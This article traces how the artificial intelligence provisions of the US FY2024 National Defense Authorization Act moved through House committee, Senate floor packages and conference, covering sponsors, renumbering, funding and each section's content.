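# Legislative history of the artificial intelligence provisions in the US National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024

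## How a defense authorization bill becomes law, and AI in Congress in early 2023

Each year the US Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defense policy and authorizes defense funding but does not provide it. President Joe Biden signed the act for fiscal year 2024 on December 22, 2023, and it became Public Law 118-31. Five sections of the act, 1541 to 1545, deal with artificial intelligence and make up Subtitle E of Title XV. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, reproduces them in full in *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle E ("Artificial Intelligence")* (2023). In these sections, Congress extended a Pentagon office's authority to buy AI and ordered the design of a bug bounty program, which would pay outsiders to find flaws in AI models used by the military. It also set up a prize competition for tools that detect or watermark AI-generated content, asked for a long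 list of plans and guidance, and commissioned a study of weaknesses in military AI.

More AI sections appear elsewhere in the act. Some of this text began in the House bill, H.R. 2670, and some in the Senate bill, S. 2226. Tracing it to its source requires some knowledge of how Congress writes this law.

### Authorizing is not appropriating

The NDAA creates or changes programs and states how much Congress thinks each should get. It generally does not give agencies budget authority, the legal power to commit money to goods and services, which comes from appropriations acts. *FY2024 NDAA Funding Authorizations and Legislative Activity* (McGarry 2024), a Congressional Research Service report, puts the total authorized for fiscal year 2024 at $874.2 billion, the amount President Biden had requested.

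A statute requires Congress to authorize defense programs every year, but nothing happens if Congress does not. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has concluded that an appropriation is just as valid without an authorization as with one. McGarry therefore treats an authorized amount as an indicator of funding, not as a minimum or maximum.

The amounts authorized and appropriated can differ widely. *FY24 NDAA AI Tracker* (Kaushik, Alexander and Titus, 2023) follows the main development account of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), who leads the Defense Department's work on AI. The administration requested $615.2 million. The House NDAA authorized $570.2 million, and the Senate NDAA authorized the full request. Senate appropriators provided only $246.0 million, mostly because they moved work to other programs, while the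 House appropriations bill provided $704.5 million.

By contrast, a policy provision, such as an order that the Secretary of Defense write a plan or brief a committee by a certain date, is law whatever the appropriators do. Most of the 2023 AI text is of this kind, and it requires staff time more than money. In the AI subtitle, only the bug bounty section has the proviso "subject to the availability of appropriations".

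### Why other proposals climb aboard

Fiscal year 2024 was the 63rd in a row for which Congress enacted a defense authorization, including the 2021 act, which it passed over a presidential veto. Many of the authorities in the law expire when the fiscal year ends on September 30, which gives members a deadline. Since fiscal year 2020, the act has been an average of 85 days late, by McGarry's count.

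Most bills never become law, so members of Congress look for one that is likely to pass and attach their proposals to it. The NDAA often carries legislation that belongs to other committees, sometimes as whole extra divisions, partly because it is enacted regularly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on navigating the NDAA. The *FY2024 NDAA Emerging Technology Provisions Tracker* from CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, lists a State Department authorization, an intelligence authorization and a request for reports on AI in banking in the Senate's 2023 version.

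A member of the House Armed Services Committee whose amendment touches another committee's jurisdiction typically needs a letter from the chair of that committee waiving its right to review the amendment. Without the waiver, the other committee could hold up the whole bill.

### From the chairman's mark to the signature

The yearly cycle begins with the President's budget request, which Biden submitted on March 9, 2023. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees hold hearings on the request and then draft separate bills. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the NDAA process describes how each subcommittee chair writes a draft, or mark, of one part of the bill. The full committee's chair writes the chairman's mark, which covers matters outside any subcommittee's jurisdiction, such as acquisition policy and the organization of the Defense Department.

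Committee members then debate the drafts and vote on amendments in sessions called markups, first in subcommittee and then in full committee. The Senate committee holds most of its markups in private, so outsiders often cannot tell which senator first proposed a given provision. In 2023 it opened one of its seven subcommittee markups to the public and closed the full committee's sessions. After markup, the committee reports the bill (sends it to the full chamber) and files a written report explaining it.

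On the House floor, a special rule from the Rules Committee determines which amendments members may offer. There can be hundreds, and the House adopts many of them en bloc, meaning it votes once on a group of amendments. The Senate relies on unanimous consent instead, so a single objection can stall an amendment. Floor leaders of both parties gather uncontested amendments into a manager's package, which the Senate adds to the bill as a group. If senators will not agree to end debate, ending it typically takes 60 votes.

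The two chambers must then pass identical text before it can go to the President. They can send versions back and forth until they agree, or appoint a conference committee, drawn mainly from the two Armed Services Committees, to write one text from the two bills. Congress did not use a conference for the fiscal 2022 and 2023 acts but used one again for fiscal 2024. Neither chamber can amend the conferees' text, so members must accept or reject it as a whole. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2024 NDAA* (2024), the House passed its bill on July 14, 2023, the Senate passed its bill on July 27, the conferees filed their report on December 6, and both chambers approved it the following week.

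Right after passing S. 2226, the Senate took up H.R. 2670, replaced its contents with those of S. 2226, and passed it too. Both chambers had then passed versions of the same numbered bill, as conference procedure requires. Official documents therefore call the Senate's text "the Senate amendment", although it was a complete bill.

### Which of the documents bind

Only the text that both chambers pass and the President signs is law. The committee reports also contain instructions to officials, often with deadlines, but members never vote on the reports or amend them on the floor. These instructions are called directive report language. According to the Congressional Research Service, such language "is not legally binding", though officials generally treat it as a mandate. They have good reason to, because the committee that wrote the instructions will also write next year's bill.

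The joint explanatory statement comes with the conference report. In it the conferees go through the bill section by section, setting out what each chamber had proposed and what they agreed. The entries follow a formula. One from the fiscal 2021 act, in Wifcon's *Acquisition Authority of the Director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center*, notes that the House bill contained a provision, that the Senate amendment contained "no similar provision", and that the Senate "recedes with edits". To recede is to give up one's own chamber's position in favor of the other's. Here the Senate accepted a House idea and changed its details. (The more usual phrase is "recedes with an amendment".)

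A separate part of the statement lists the provisions that the conferees left out. Like a committee report, the statement is not law, but conferees also use it to give instructions. In a passage of the 2023 statement that Wifcon reproduces, they direct the Secretary of Defense to brief the Armed Services Committees by March 1, 2024 on foreign influence in online tutoring services. A proposal dropped from the bill can therefore still create work for the Pentagon, so anyone tracing a proposal has to read both the bill and the statement.

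### Section numbers change along the way

Provisions are hard to track by section number because staff renumber them when floor amendments are added, and conferees renumber them again when they merge the House and Senate bills, sometimes moving a provision to another title. The table gives the section numbers of six proposals at each stage, all of which ended up in the AI subtitle. The committee-stage numbers come from Kaushik and colleagues, the numbers at passage from CSET, and the final numbers from the enacted text.

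| Subject | In the committee's bill | In the bill as passed | In the enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to buy AI | House 827 | House 826 | 1541 |
| AI bug bounty | Added on the floor | Senate 6097 | 1542 |
| Detection and watermarking prize | Senate 218 | Senate 218 | 1543 |
| Review of AI strategy, new guidance | Senate 222 | Senate 222 | 1544(a) |
| Process for responsible AI | House 220 | House 220 | 1544(b) |
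| Study of vulnerabilities in military AI | Added on the floor | Senate 6098 | 1545 |

The same section number can also refer to different provisions. In the Senate committee's bill, section 1541 concerned a committee on electronic warfare. At passage, section 230 of the Senate bill called for a review of AI investment, while section 230 of the House bill called for an audit of defense money reaching Chinese laboratories. Three Senate provisions on cyber and data matters each rose by 100, from 1604, 1605 and 1622 in committee to 1704, 1705 and 1722 at passage, presumably because a new title was added before them.

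The safe way to match a section of the final act to earlier House and Senate proposals is to compare titles and then wording, because conferees sometimes combine two proposals under one heading. In Section 1544, for example, the first subsection matches a Senate provision on strategy, and the second matches a House provision on responsible use.

### The law and policy already in place

Congress was not starting from nothing in 2023. Much of the AI text amends or cites earlier documents.

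The oldest of these is the Defense Department's 2018 AI strategy. Patrick Shanahan, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, approved a classified version in June 2018, and the department released a public summary on February 12, 2019, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019). In the summary, the department committed to faster adoption of AI and to "military ethics and AI safety", and gave the leading role to a new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. By 2023 the strategy was five years old and predated the chatbots, and Congress required a procedure for reviewing it periodically in section 1544.

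Section 808 of the fiscal 2021 NDAA required the Secretary of Defense to delegate to that center's director the acquisition authority of an agency head, along with at least ten full-time staff from the department's existing workforce. The director could commit no more than $75 million a year to new contracts in fiscal years 2021 through 2025, and the authority was to end on October 1, 2025. The department had to send Congress a plan 30 days before using the authority and demonstrate a working capability by March 15, 2022. Section 1541 of the 2023 act amends this text.

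Before those edits, the office of the CDAO had succeeded the center and taken charge of the Defense Digital Service, a team of software specialists. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks created the post of CDAO by memorandum on December 8, 2021, effective February 1, 2022. The second memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), transferred the center's acquisition authority to the CDAO. The 2023 text therefore has "the Office" where section 808 originally had "the Center", and its heading refers to a "senior official" for AI instead of the center's director.

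Directive 3000.09 is the Defense Department's own policy on autonomous weapons, so the department can rewrite it without Congress. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), took effect on January 25, 2023 and replaced one from 2012. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Exceptions include some supervised systems that defend bases or ships against attack. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, judged that the revision clarified the old policy more than it changed it. The House's 2023 bill would have required the department to notify Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive.

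### Congress and AI in the first half of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and more powerful language models and chatbots followed in the spring of 2023. Members of Congress had talked about AI for years, but Ambrose (2023), writing for the American Physical Society, described a "frenzy of activity" on Capitol Hill after the spring releases. In mid-June, *Congress is finally taking AI seriously* (Hodge, 2023) described 11 AI bills, on subjects ranging from election advertisements to mental health apps for teenagers.

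Much of the Senate's effort went into learning about AI. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer arranged three closed briefings for senators over the summer, the first on June 13. Later in June, he announced the SAFE Innovation Framework, a plan for developing legislation, with the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Todd Young and Mike Rounds. Its broad aims included national security, accountability for misuse, and AI systems that can explain their conclusions. The plan also included a series of expert "insight forums", which did not begin until September. There was no agreed bill to accompany the framework. In October, *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2023), a survey by the law firm Covington, still counted three competing versions of a comprehensive regime, two in the Senate and one in the House.

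The Washington Examiner's *Senate stalls on artificial intelligence legislation while Schumer organizes 'forums'* reported that Majority Leader Schumer had indicated AI legislation was very unlikely to move before 2024. That left the defense bill, which was already on its way to the floor. Schumer called it the Senate's first chance that year to pass a real AI bill, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Congress "Completed Preparations for AI Regulation through National Defense Authorization Act*, and in July Fox News reported that senators of both parties would push AI amendments to it.

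AI also suited the bill because Congress could tell the Defense Department how to buy, test and secure its own AI without first settling whether or how to regulate private companies, the question holding up other AI legislation. But little that fits in a defense bill reaches the civilian market. When the House cleared the final text in December, Axios' *What you need to know about AI in the NDAA* (2023) described small items in must-pass bills as the only AI policy shifts Congress could manage for the time being.

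## The House bill, June and July 2023

H.R. 2670 got nearly all of its AI text in committee. Subcommittees of the House Armed Services Committee considered their drafts on June 13 and 14, 2023. The full committee met on June 21 to amend the bill, then approved it 58 to 1. The House passed it 219 to 210 on July 14. The AI provisions hardly changed between the two votes, apart from two additions on the floor.

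### The committee's amendments

The Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation handles much of the Pentagon's research and software policy. *Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation En Bloc #1* (2023) combined 52 amendments in the subcommittee's area for the full committee's markup. The package included amendments from both Republicans and Democrats, on subjects ranging from 5G networks in the Middle East to travel bookings. The committee evidently adopted the main AI amendments in the package, since the bill it reported contains matching provisions.

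Tom Cole, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired the Rules Committee, told the House that the House Armed Services Committee had considered 760 amendments in markup and adopted 731 of them (*Providing for Consideration of H.R. 2670, National Defense Authorization Act*, Congressional Record, 2023).

The table shows the main AI provisions of the House bill, with the section numbers that CSET gives for the version the House passed.

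| Section | Subject | Sponsor | Where it entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | Process for responsible AI | Apparently Sara Jacobs (D-CA) | Committee |
| 264 | Study of a central platform for autonomy software | None named | Committee |
| 266 | Notice to Congress of changes to Directive 3000.09 | Andy Kim (D-NJ) | Committee |
| 826 | Larger and longer authority for the CDAO to buy AI | None named | Committee |
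| 930 | Framework for classifying autonomous capabilities | None named | Committee |
| 1087 | Compliance with auditors' recommendations on AI | Ken Buck (R-CO) | Floor |
| 1089 | One overseer of predictive maintenance in each service | Ken Buck (R-CO) | Floor |
| 1503 | Buying AI tools for cyber defense | Apparently Morgan Luttrell (R-TX) | Committee |
| Uncertain | AI pilot program for aerial refueling | Pat Fallon (R-TX) | Committee |

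### Responsible use and autonomous weapons

Sara Jacobs's amendment called for a process to report and fix AI "deemed not responsible". It had no section number at that stage, but its subject and wording match section 220. Under that section, the CDAO would set clear standards for responsible AI, assess whether systems in use met them, and correct those that did not.

Section 266, the 30-day notice requirement for changes to Directive 3000.09, came from an amendment by Andy Kim. The department would have had to brief Congress on any change and explain and justify it, but Congress would have gained no power to block the change.

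Two other provisions concerned the development and planning of autonomous systems. Section 264 required a study of whether the department should have one central platform for developing and testing autonomy software. The study would cover work already under way and identify systems that could use such software where GPS or communications were unavailable, as they often are when an enemy jams signals. Section 930 required the department to develop a common framework for classifying autonomous capabilities, to make it easier to plan and pay for autonomous systems across the department.

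### Buying and using AI

Section 826 had the most direct effect on the CDAO's powers. It raised the yearly limit on new contracts from $75 million to $125 million, and Kaushik and colleagues report that it also moved the end date from 2025 to 2029.

Neither tracker lists a sponsor for sections 264, 826 or 930, and none of the three matches an amendment in the June 21 package. Sections 826 and 930 most likely came from the chairman's mark, the draft by committee chairman Mike Rogers of Alabama, because it normally covers their subjects, acquisition and the organization of the department. They could also have come from an amendment in another package.

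Pat Fallon's amendment created a pilot program in aerial refueling, which is much harder to schedule when an enemy can attack the tankers or their bases. Fallon proposed using AI to do the calculations and help plan and resource the operations, followed by a report to both Armed Services Committees. According to Kaushik and colleagues, the committee's bill assigned the program to the CDAO, the Pentagon's acquisition chief and the Air Force, but asked them only to consider using AI.

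The pilot's section number is unclear. Kaushik and colleagues list both the pilot and Kim's provision as section 266, so one of the two entries must be wrong. CSET also lists Kim's provision as section 266, and does not include the pilot among its entries on AI, autonomy or the CDAO.

Morgan Luttrell's amendment would have had the official who buys cyber data products for the whole department consider AI tools that can detect threats on a network without a live internet connection. Section 1503 of the passed bill gave the same official the duty and authority to evaluate and buy AI-enabled cyber tools. The package also included technical corrections on the CDAO from Nick LaLota, a New York Republican. These were presumably meant to update laws that still named the center the CDAO had replaced.

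### What the committee asked for in its report

The House Committee on Armed Services' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023), House Report 118-125, is dated June 30, nine days after the markup. Committee members can amend the report during markup, and many of the 52 amendments in the June 21 package changed the report but not the bill.

These amendments follow a pattern. One from Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, begins with a request for new directive report language "in the appropriate place in the report". It then describes a concern that contractors were rebuilding features that the developers of open-source software already sold, and ends by directing the department's chief information officer to report to the committee by March 1, 2024. An amendment to the bill itself would add a new section to a numbered title, in statutory language.

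Andy Kim offered both the notice requirement in section 266 of the bill and report language on "the legal implications of lethal autonomy". Report language doesn't need the Senate's agreement, so the question could still go to the Pentagon if conferees dropped section 266.

Several other amendments in the package brought AI or closely related subjects into the report:

- Michael Turner, an Ohio Republican, asked the Secretary of Defense to describe the department's language translation capabilities and the technologies it was using to augment them.
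- Luttrell asked for a briefing on how the department labels the data it produces. Software depends on such labels to find and use data, and AI systems often learn from them.
- Marilyn Strickland, a Washington Democrat, proposed an item on using data from edge computers, which process information near where it is collected, for AI-enabled training.
- Rob Wittman, a Virginia Republican, wanted an analysis of the interfaces through which people would work with autonomous systems in military operations.

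Jeff Jackson, a North Carolina Democrat, sought a report on the AI capabilities of foreign adversaries and what they meant for national security. CSET lists no such section among the AI provisions of the passed bill, so this request may also have ended up in the committee's report.

### The cut to the CDAO's budget

The committee widened the CDAO's authority to sign contracts but cut $45 million from the $615.2 million requested for the office's main development account. Its brief explanation, as quoted by Kaushik and colleagues, was "insufficient justification" for $40 million of the cut and "program decrease" for the other $5 million.

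"Insufficient justification" suggests that the committee thought the budget documents had not explained what the $40 million was for. It does not mean that members opposed the work. "Program decrease" gives no reason, and neither label identifies a project the committee wanted to stop.

The cut was about 7 percent of the account. The committee left the CDAO's two smaller development and research lines at the requested $34.4 million and $17.2 million. It also added $2.75 million for training courses for senior leaders, for which the administration had requested no money. Across the four lines, the office's authorized total fell by $42.25 million, or about 6 percent.

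The bill also authorized $88.2 million to build a center in Philadelphia for AI control of naval machinery, $10 million for machine learning to monitor radio signals for the Space Force, and $6 million for AI decision aids in Army missile defense. The administration had requested none of this money. The total is more than twice what the committee cut from the CDAO, so it is hard to read that cut as a sign of doubt about military AI in general.

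The funding table is also consistent with section 826. The section set a ceiling on the contracts the CDAO could sign under its own authority, while the table recommended how much money the office should have. A higher ceiling is still useful to an office with a somewhat smaller budget, especially if its contracts are reaching the old limit.

### Two rules for the floor

The House needed two special rules to finish considering the bill. The Rules Committee met at 11 p.m. on July 11 to approve the first, which it explained in *Providing for Consideration of the Bill (H.R. 2670) to Authorize Appropriations* (H. Rept. 118-141, 2023). All nine Republicans voted for the rule and all four Democrats voted against it.

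This rule replaced the Armed Services Committee's text with a new version, Rules Committee Print 118-10, which became the base for all floor amendments. The rule allowed a fixed list of amendments, each with ten minutes of debate.

The rule also let the Armed Services chairman offer any remaining amendments on the list together in packages, or en bloc. Each package got 40 minutes of debate, split between the chairman and the committee's senior Democrat. No one could amend a package or demand a separate vote on part of it, so a member who opposed one AI amendment would have had to vote against the whole package.

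The first rule did not provide for a final vote. Republican leaders were still negotiating with members on their party's right over which of the more divisive amendments to allow. The Rules Committee then produced a second rule, accompanied by H. Rept. 118-142. The new rule allowed 80 more amendments, cut debate on each en bloc package to 30 minutes, and provided for a vote on final passage.

Rules Committee Chairman Tom Cole said on July 12 that the first rule allowed 290 amendments, but on July 13 he said it allowed 289. The second rule allowed 80 more, for a total of 369 or 370. By Cole's count, members had submitted more than 1,500, a record. Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that fewer than a quarter had reached the floor, compared with more than half when Democrats controlled the House.

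### AI amendments on the floor

The first rule's list included an amendment from Ken Buck on "fragmentation" among the Defense Department bodies working on AI. The idea came from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which had recommended better coordination among them in its 2023 annual report on duplication and overlap in government. Agencies do not have to follow GAO recommendations, but Buck's amendment would have legally required the department to certify within a year of enactment that it had issued the guidance GAO wanted.

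It became section 1087 of the passed bill, so the House must have adopted it. The House must also have adopted another Buck amendment, which became section 1089 and required each military service to put one body in charge of predictive maintenance. CSET counts section 1089 as an AI provision because predictive maintenance uses software to analyze equipment data and estimate when parts will fail.

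Two more amendments on the list would have stated the "sense of Congress", an opinion with no legal force. Byron Donalds, a Florida Republican, wanted to encourage the armed forces to use innovative technologies, including AI and quantum information science. Guy Reschenthaler, a Pennsylvania Republican, wanted to praise the Army Artificial Intelligence Integration Center and encourage the Army to expand its efforts. The center is in Pittsburgh, and the amendment's five sponsors, one of them a Democrat, all represented Pennsylvania.

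The outcome of these two amendments is less certain. The House Committee on Rules wrote its list before the votes, so the list does not show whether they passed. CSET includes neither among the AI provisions of the passed bill, though it may have left out statements of opinion. Both were typical of the amendments that the House groups into an en bloc package and votes on together. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, said on July 13 that the House had already passed four bipartisan packages, "by voice vote even". In a voice vote members call out together, so the record does not show how each one voted.

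It is also unclear what happened to a proposed National Digital Reserve Corps, a pool of civilian technologists whom the government could call on part-time. CSET does not include the corps among the passed bill's AI, autonomy or CDAO provisions. The Rules Committee may have kept the proposal off the floor, as it did most submitted amendments, or the House may have considered and rejected it.

### Why the vote was close

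Nearly all Democrats voted against the bill on July 14, although the committee's Democrats had supported it almost unanimously three weeks earlier. They turned against it because of amendments on social issues, most of which came to the floor under the second rule.

In the Congressional Record's *Providing for Further Consideration of H.R. 2670, National Defense Authorization Act* (2023), McGovern described 70 of that rule's 80 amendments as Republican, six as bipartisan and four as Democratic. He said Republican leaders were giving in to a small group on the right that was threatening to bring down the bill. He objected to amendments on abortion, LGBTQ rights and diversity programs. He also complained that the leadership had replaced a bipartisan amendment against sending cluster bombs to any country with one that applied only to Ukraine.

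The best known of the disputed amendments, from Texas Republican Ronny Jackson, targeted the Pentagon's policy of paying travel costs for service members who had to leave their state for an abortion. The House adopted it 221 to 213 (Congressional Record, *Announcement by the Acting Chair*, 2023). On the last morning, members were still arguing over race in admissions to the military academies and a ban on spending to carry out President Biden's climate orders (Congressional Record, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024*, 2023).

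The AI provisions do not explain the lost votes. Apart from Buck's two amendments, the main AI sections were already in the bill when the committee approved it 58 to 1. Buck's amendments dealt with coordination and maintenance, and McGovern raised neither in his complaints about the rule. Cole told colleagues on both sides not to make too much of the day's wins and losses, since the bill still had to go through a Democratic Senate and a conference.

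## The Senate bill, June and July 2023

Senators added more than half of the AI sections in S. 2226 on the Senate floor, whereas the House bill got nearly all of its AI text in committee. The Senate Armed Services Committee marked up S. 2226 on June 22 and 23, 2023. The floor additions came through two manager's packages, an amendment on investment in China, and authorization bills for the State Department and the intelligence agencies. The Senate passed the amended bill on July 27 by 86 votes to 11.

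The table uses the section numbers of S. 2226 as passed.

| Section | Subject | Sponsor | Where it entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 218 | Competition to detect and watermark generative AI | None named | Committee |
| 221 | Prize competitions for business software, with AI as one option | None named | Committee |
| 222 | AI plans, strategies and guidance | None named | Committee |
| 225 | Briefing on the Semantic Forensics program | None named | Committee |
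| 230 | Review of AI investment | Mark Warner (D-VA) | Second manager's package |
| 332 | Automation and AI in shipyards | None named | Committee |
| Apparently 1085 | Notice of US investment in Chinese technologies | Bob Casey (D-PA) and John Cornyn (R-TX) | Floor vote, July 25 |
| 1705 | Management of data assets | None named | Committee |
| 1722 | Digital content provenance | None named | Committee |
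| 1725 | Control of data and a CDAO Governing Council | Apparently Joe Manchin (D-WV) | Second manager's package |
| 6096 to 6099 | Financial regulators, bug bounties, vulnerability study, data sharing | Schumer, Rounds, Young and Heinrich | First manager's package |
| 6303 | Chief AI officer for the State Department | None named | State Department authorization |
| 513 (intelligence) | AI policies for the intelligence agencies | None named | Intelligence authorization |

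### What came out of committee

Jack Reed, the Rhode Island Democrat who chaired the committee, reported S. 2226 on July 11 as an original bill, meaning one the committee drafted itself. Reed is therefore listed as the sponsor of the whole bill, regardless of who proposed each part. The committee's report, S. Rept. 118-58, is dated July 12.

According to the Congressional Record, Roger Wicker of Mississippi, the committee's senior Republican, told the Senate that the committee's draft had 1,217 provisions, 504 of them included at members' request, and that the committee considered another 240 amendments in markup. Republican leader Mitch McConnell gave different figures, 445 amendments considered and 286 adopted, so the two were probably counting different things. Either way, many proposals were in the draft before markup began, which makes their authors harder to identify.

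### Detecting and marking AI-generated content

Section 218 required the Secretary of Defense to hold a prize competition for tools that detect or watermark the output of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video. Companies, universities, government agencies and federally funded research centers could enter. The competition had to start within 270 days and end on December 31, 2025, and the text set no prize amount. The competition was meant to move successful tools from prototype to production for the armed forces.

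The section defined watermarking as "embedding a piece of data onto detected artificial intelligence generated digital content". This was unusual, because developers normally embed a watermark as a model produces the content, so that other people can later recognize it as AI-generated. Under the Senate's definition, someone would first have to detect that a model had made the content and then mark it, so the watermark would be only as reliable as the detection.

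DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, already had a program, Semantic Forensics, for detecting manipulated media. Section 225 required a briefing within 180 days on what was keeping the program out of operational use. The briefing had to cover legal and policy problems, including limits on using and testing the tools with publicly available information, and identify other federal agencies with the authority to solve them. These problems could have affected the competition's winners too, because the military might not have been allowed to run their detectors on public material.

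Section 1722 dealt with digital content provenance, meaning records of a file's origin and edits. These records can show that a photograph is genuine, whereas a detector looks for signs that an image is fake.

### Thirteen tasks in one section

Section 222 was the broadest of the committee's AI provisions. It gave the Secretary of Defense 120 days after enactment to carry out 13 tasks, and another 30 days to brief Congress. The first was to set up a procedure for regularly reviewing the 2018 AI strategy, or any successor to it.

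Several of the tasks reflected the arrival of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The Secretary would have to write a strategic plan for developing, using and securing generative AI, including a policy on defending against an adversary's use of it. The department would also have to plan how to identify useful commercial language models and make them available, where appropriate, on classified networks. It would need two more plans, one for protecting its own models and data and one for defending its people and systems against hostile AI. The plan for defending against hostile AI would have to identify organizations within the department that could supply red teams, which attack a system to test it.

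The Secretary would also assess how many technical workers the department needed, and whether its basic AI courses were good enough for non-technical staff and senior leaders. The Secretary would set a timeline for the CDAO and the military departments to agree on common terms, and give contracting officials a policy for protecting the intellectual property of companies that placed algorithms in a department repository.

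The section also called for guidance on enforcing ethics policies, measuring performance, and finding and reducing bias in algorithms. This overlapped with the House's section 220 on responsible AI, which gave the work to the CDAO.

The last required task was to clarify the guidance on when people should oversee or intervene in AI that generates "offensive or lethal courses of action for tactical operations". Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous weapons, but this wording also covers software that suggests a plan of attack to a commander. The Senate text did not set a minimum level of human involvement.

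The committee's remaining AI provisions were narrower. Section 332 called for a strategy and an assessment on using automation and AI to make shipyards work better. Section 221 required prize competitions by September 2028 to modernize business systems such as payroll and accounting, and the organizers had to consider including AI as an area. Section 1705 covered how the department's chief digital officer manages data assets.

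### The four senators' amendments

On July 19, Majority Leader Schumer called up amendment 935 on Reed's behalf. The amendment was a substitute for the whole bill, and the Congressional Research Service (2024) describes it as the text of S. 2226 with additional provisions. These included the first manager's package of 51 amendments, of which 21 came from Republicans, 21 from Democrats and nine from both parties. Senate committees had worked on the substitute over the previous weekend.

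Four of the package's provisions came from Schumer, Rounds, Young and Heinrich. The Senate accepted the substitute by unanimous consent on July 27, just before the vote on the bill. It never voted on the four provisions separately, so no roll call shows how much support the AI amendments had.

Schumer explained the purpose of the AI provisions in a floor speech on July 18, printed in the Congressional Record (2023). He called them "early initial steps" that would "boost AI oversight within the national security space". He mentioned increased data sharing in the Defense Department, studies of risks such as poor explainability (the difficulty of knowing why a system produced a given result), and bug bounties.

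An organization running a bug bounty announces which systems outsiders may test and under what rules, and pays for each valid report of a flaw. The flaw might be a way around a password check in ordinary software, or a prompt that makes an AI model reveal confidential data or ignore its instructions. Schumer called the people who do this work "ethical hackers" in a second speech, in the Congressional Record (2023) for July 19.

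DefenseScoop's *Lawmakers pass AI ‘Group of Four’ amendments package in Senate NDAA* gives the wording of the four amendments. Section 6097 directed the CDAO to develop a bug bounty program for "foundational artificial intelligence models" that the department was integrating into its missions and operations. It defined such a model as an adaptive generative model, trained on broad unlabeled data, that can do different tasks "with minimal fine-tuning". This definition covers large language models but not a program trained only on labeled photographs to recognize vehicles.

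The section also required the Secretary to ensure, "as may be appropriate", that the department's contracts allowed for participation in the program. Private companies own many of the models the military might use, and a contract could otherwise prevent outsiders from testing them. But the phrase gave the department considerable discretion to make exceptions.

Section 6098 was broader, covering "artificial intelligence-enabled military applications" of any kind. It required the CDAO to work with DARPA, the Energy Department, the White House science office and other bodies to study weaknesses in privacy, security and accuracy, and in the government's ability to assess these systems. The study had to examine what happens as systems gain "increased agency", meaning that they act more on their own, including whether this would make new and complex behavior harder to detect. It also had to list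 the Defense Department's existing tests, audit methods, staff and facilities. The final report was due within a year of enactment.

Under section 6099, the department would review how well its components shared data and whether their systems could work together, then report its short-, medium- and long-term plans to the defense committees. The section covered data in general, which AI systems depend on.

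Section 6096 was the only one of the four amendments that did not concern defense. It required five federal financial regulators, including the Federal Reserve and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, to report on their "gap in knowledge" about AI. They had 90 days to do so, according to Akin Gump's *Lawmakers Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bill* (2023). The reports would go to the House and Senate committees that oversee banking. Three of the four amendments, including this one, called for reports, and the fourth would have created a bug bounty program.

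### AI in the State Department and intelligence bills

The committee's bill had four divisions, covering defense, military construction, energy programs and the funding tables. Before passing the bill, the Senate added authorizations for the State Department and the intelligence agencies, each with its own AI section. Section 6303, which followed a section on chief data officers for the State Department's bureaus, established a chief artificial intelligence officer for the department. Section 513 of the intelligence authorization concerned AI policies that the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the US intelligence agencies, would establish.

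The Senate did not renumber the sections of the attached bills, so citations to these sections can be ambiguous. S. 2226 as passed has two sections numbered 513, and the one in the defense part of the bill is about terms of appointment for senior officers.

### Notice of investment in China

The Casey-Cornyn amendment was the most prominent AI-related provision to get its own vote. Senators adopted it 91 to 6 on July 25. It would have required US companies to notify federal agencies when they invested in Chinese technologies such as semiconductors and AI, according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology. Casey and Cornyn had adapted it from their Outbound Investment Transparency Act. The amendment is probably section 1085 of the passed bill, titled "Protection of covered sectors".

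Most of the Senate's AI text instructed government departments, but this amendment required private investors to disclose an investment, which is a much lighter burden than a ban.

Two days later, a stricter proposal on investment in China failed. An amendment by Florida Republican Marco Rubio would have stopped the federal employees' retirement plan from investing in Chinese companies on certain government lists. Senators voted 55 to 42 in favor, but the amendment needed 60 votes. By MeriTalk's count on July 27, the Senate had voted on 24 amendments since July 19 and adopted 16 of them. The two manager's packages together contained 98 amendments.

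### The second manager's package

On the final day, Reed and Wicker offered a second package, amendment 1087. Schumer had said that morning that it would contain 48 amendments, but the clerk read out 47. The Senate adopted it 94 to 3, with Edward Markey, Rand Paul and Bernie Sanders voting no. Two of the package's provisions have AI in their headings. Summaries that describe only the first package, such as Akin Gump's, omit both.

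One became section 1725. Its text in the Congressional Record (2023) begins by providing that the CDAO would keep "the authority, but not the requirement" to access and control all data that the department's components collected or used. Section 222 already called for guidance on how the CDAO would exercise this authority, which came from the previous year's NDAA.

The rest of section 1725 created a CDAO Governing Council to oversee the "responsible, coordinated, and ethical" use of data and AI. The CDAO would lead the council, whose members would include the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and policy, the chief information officer, and the top buying official of each military department. It would meet at least twice a year. Its duties would include simplifying the department's AI organization, overseeing guidance on ethics and bias, and running an education program.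 The CDAO could also have the council check that AI spending followed department policy. The first report would be due within 180 days, with others at least every 18 months.

The text misstated two members' titles, giving "Research and Evaluation" instead of "Research and Engineering" and "Cost Analysis" instead of "Cost Assessment." The correct titles appear elsewhere in the bill, so the mistakes look like the result of hasty drafting.

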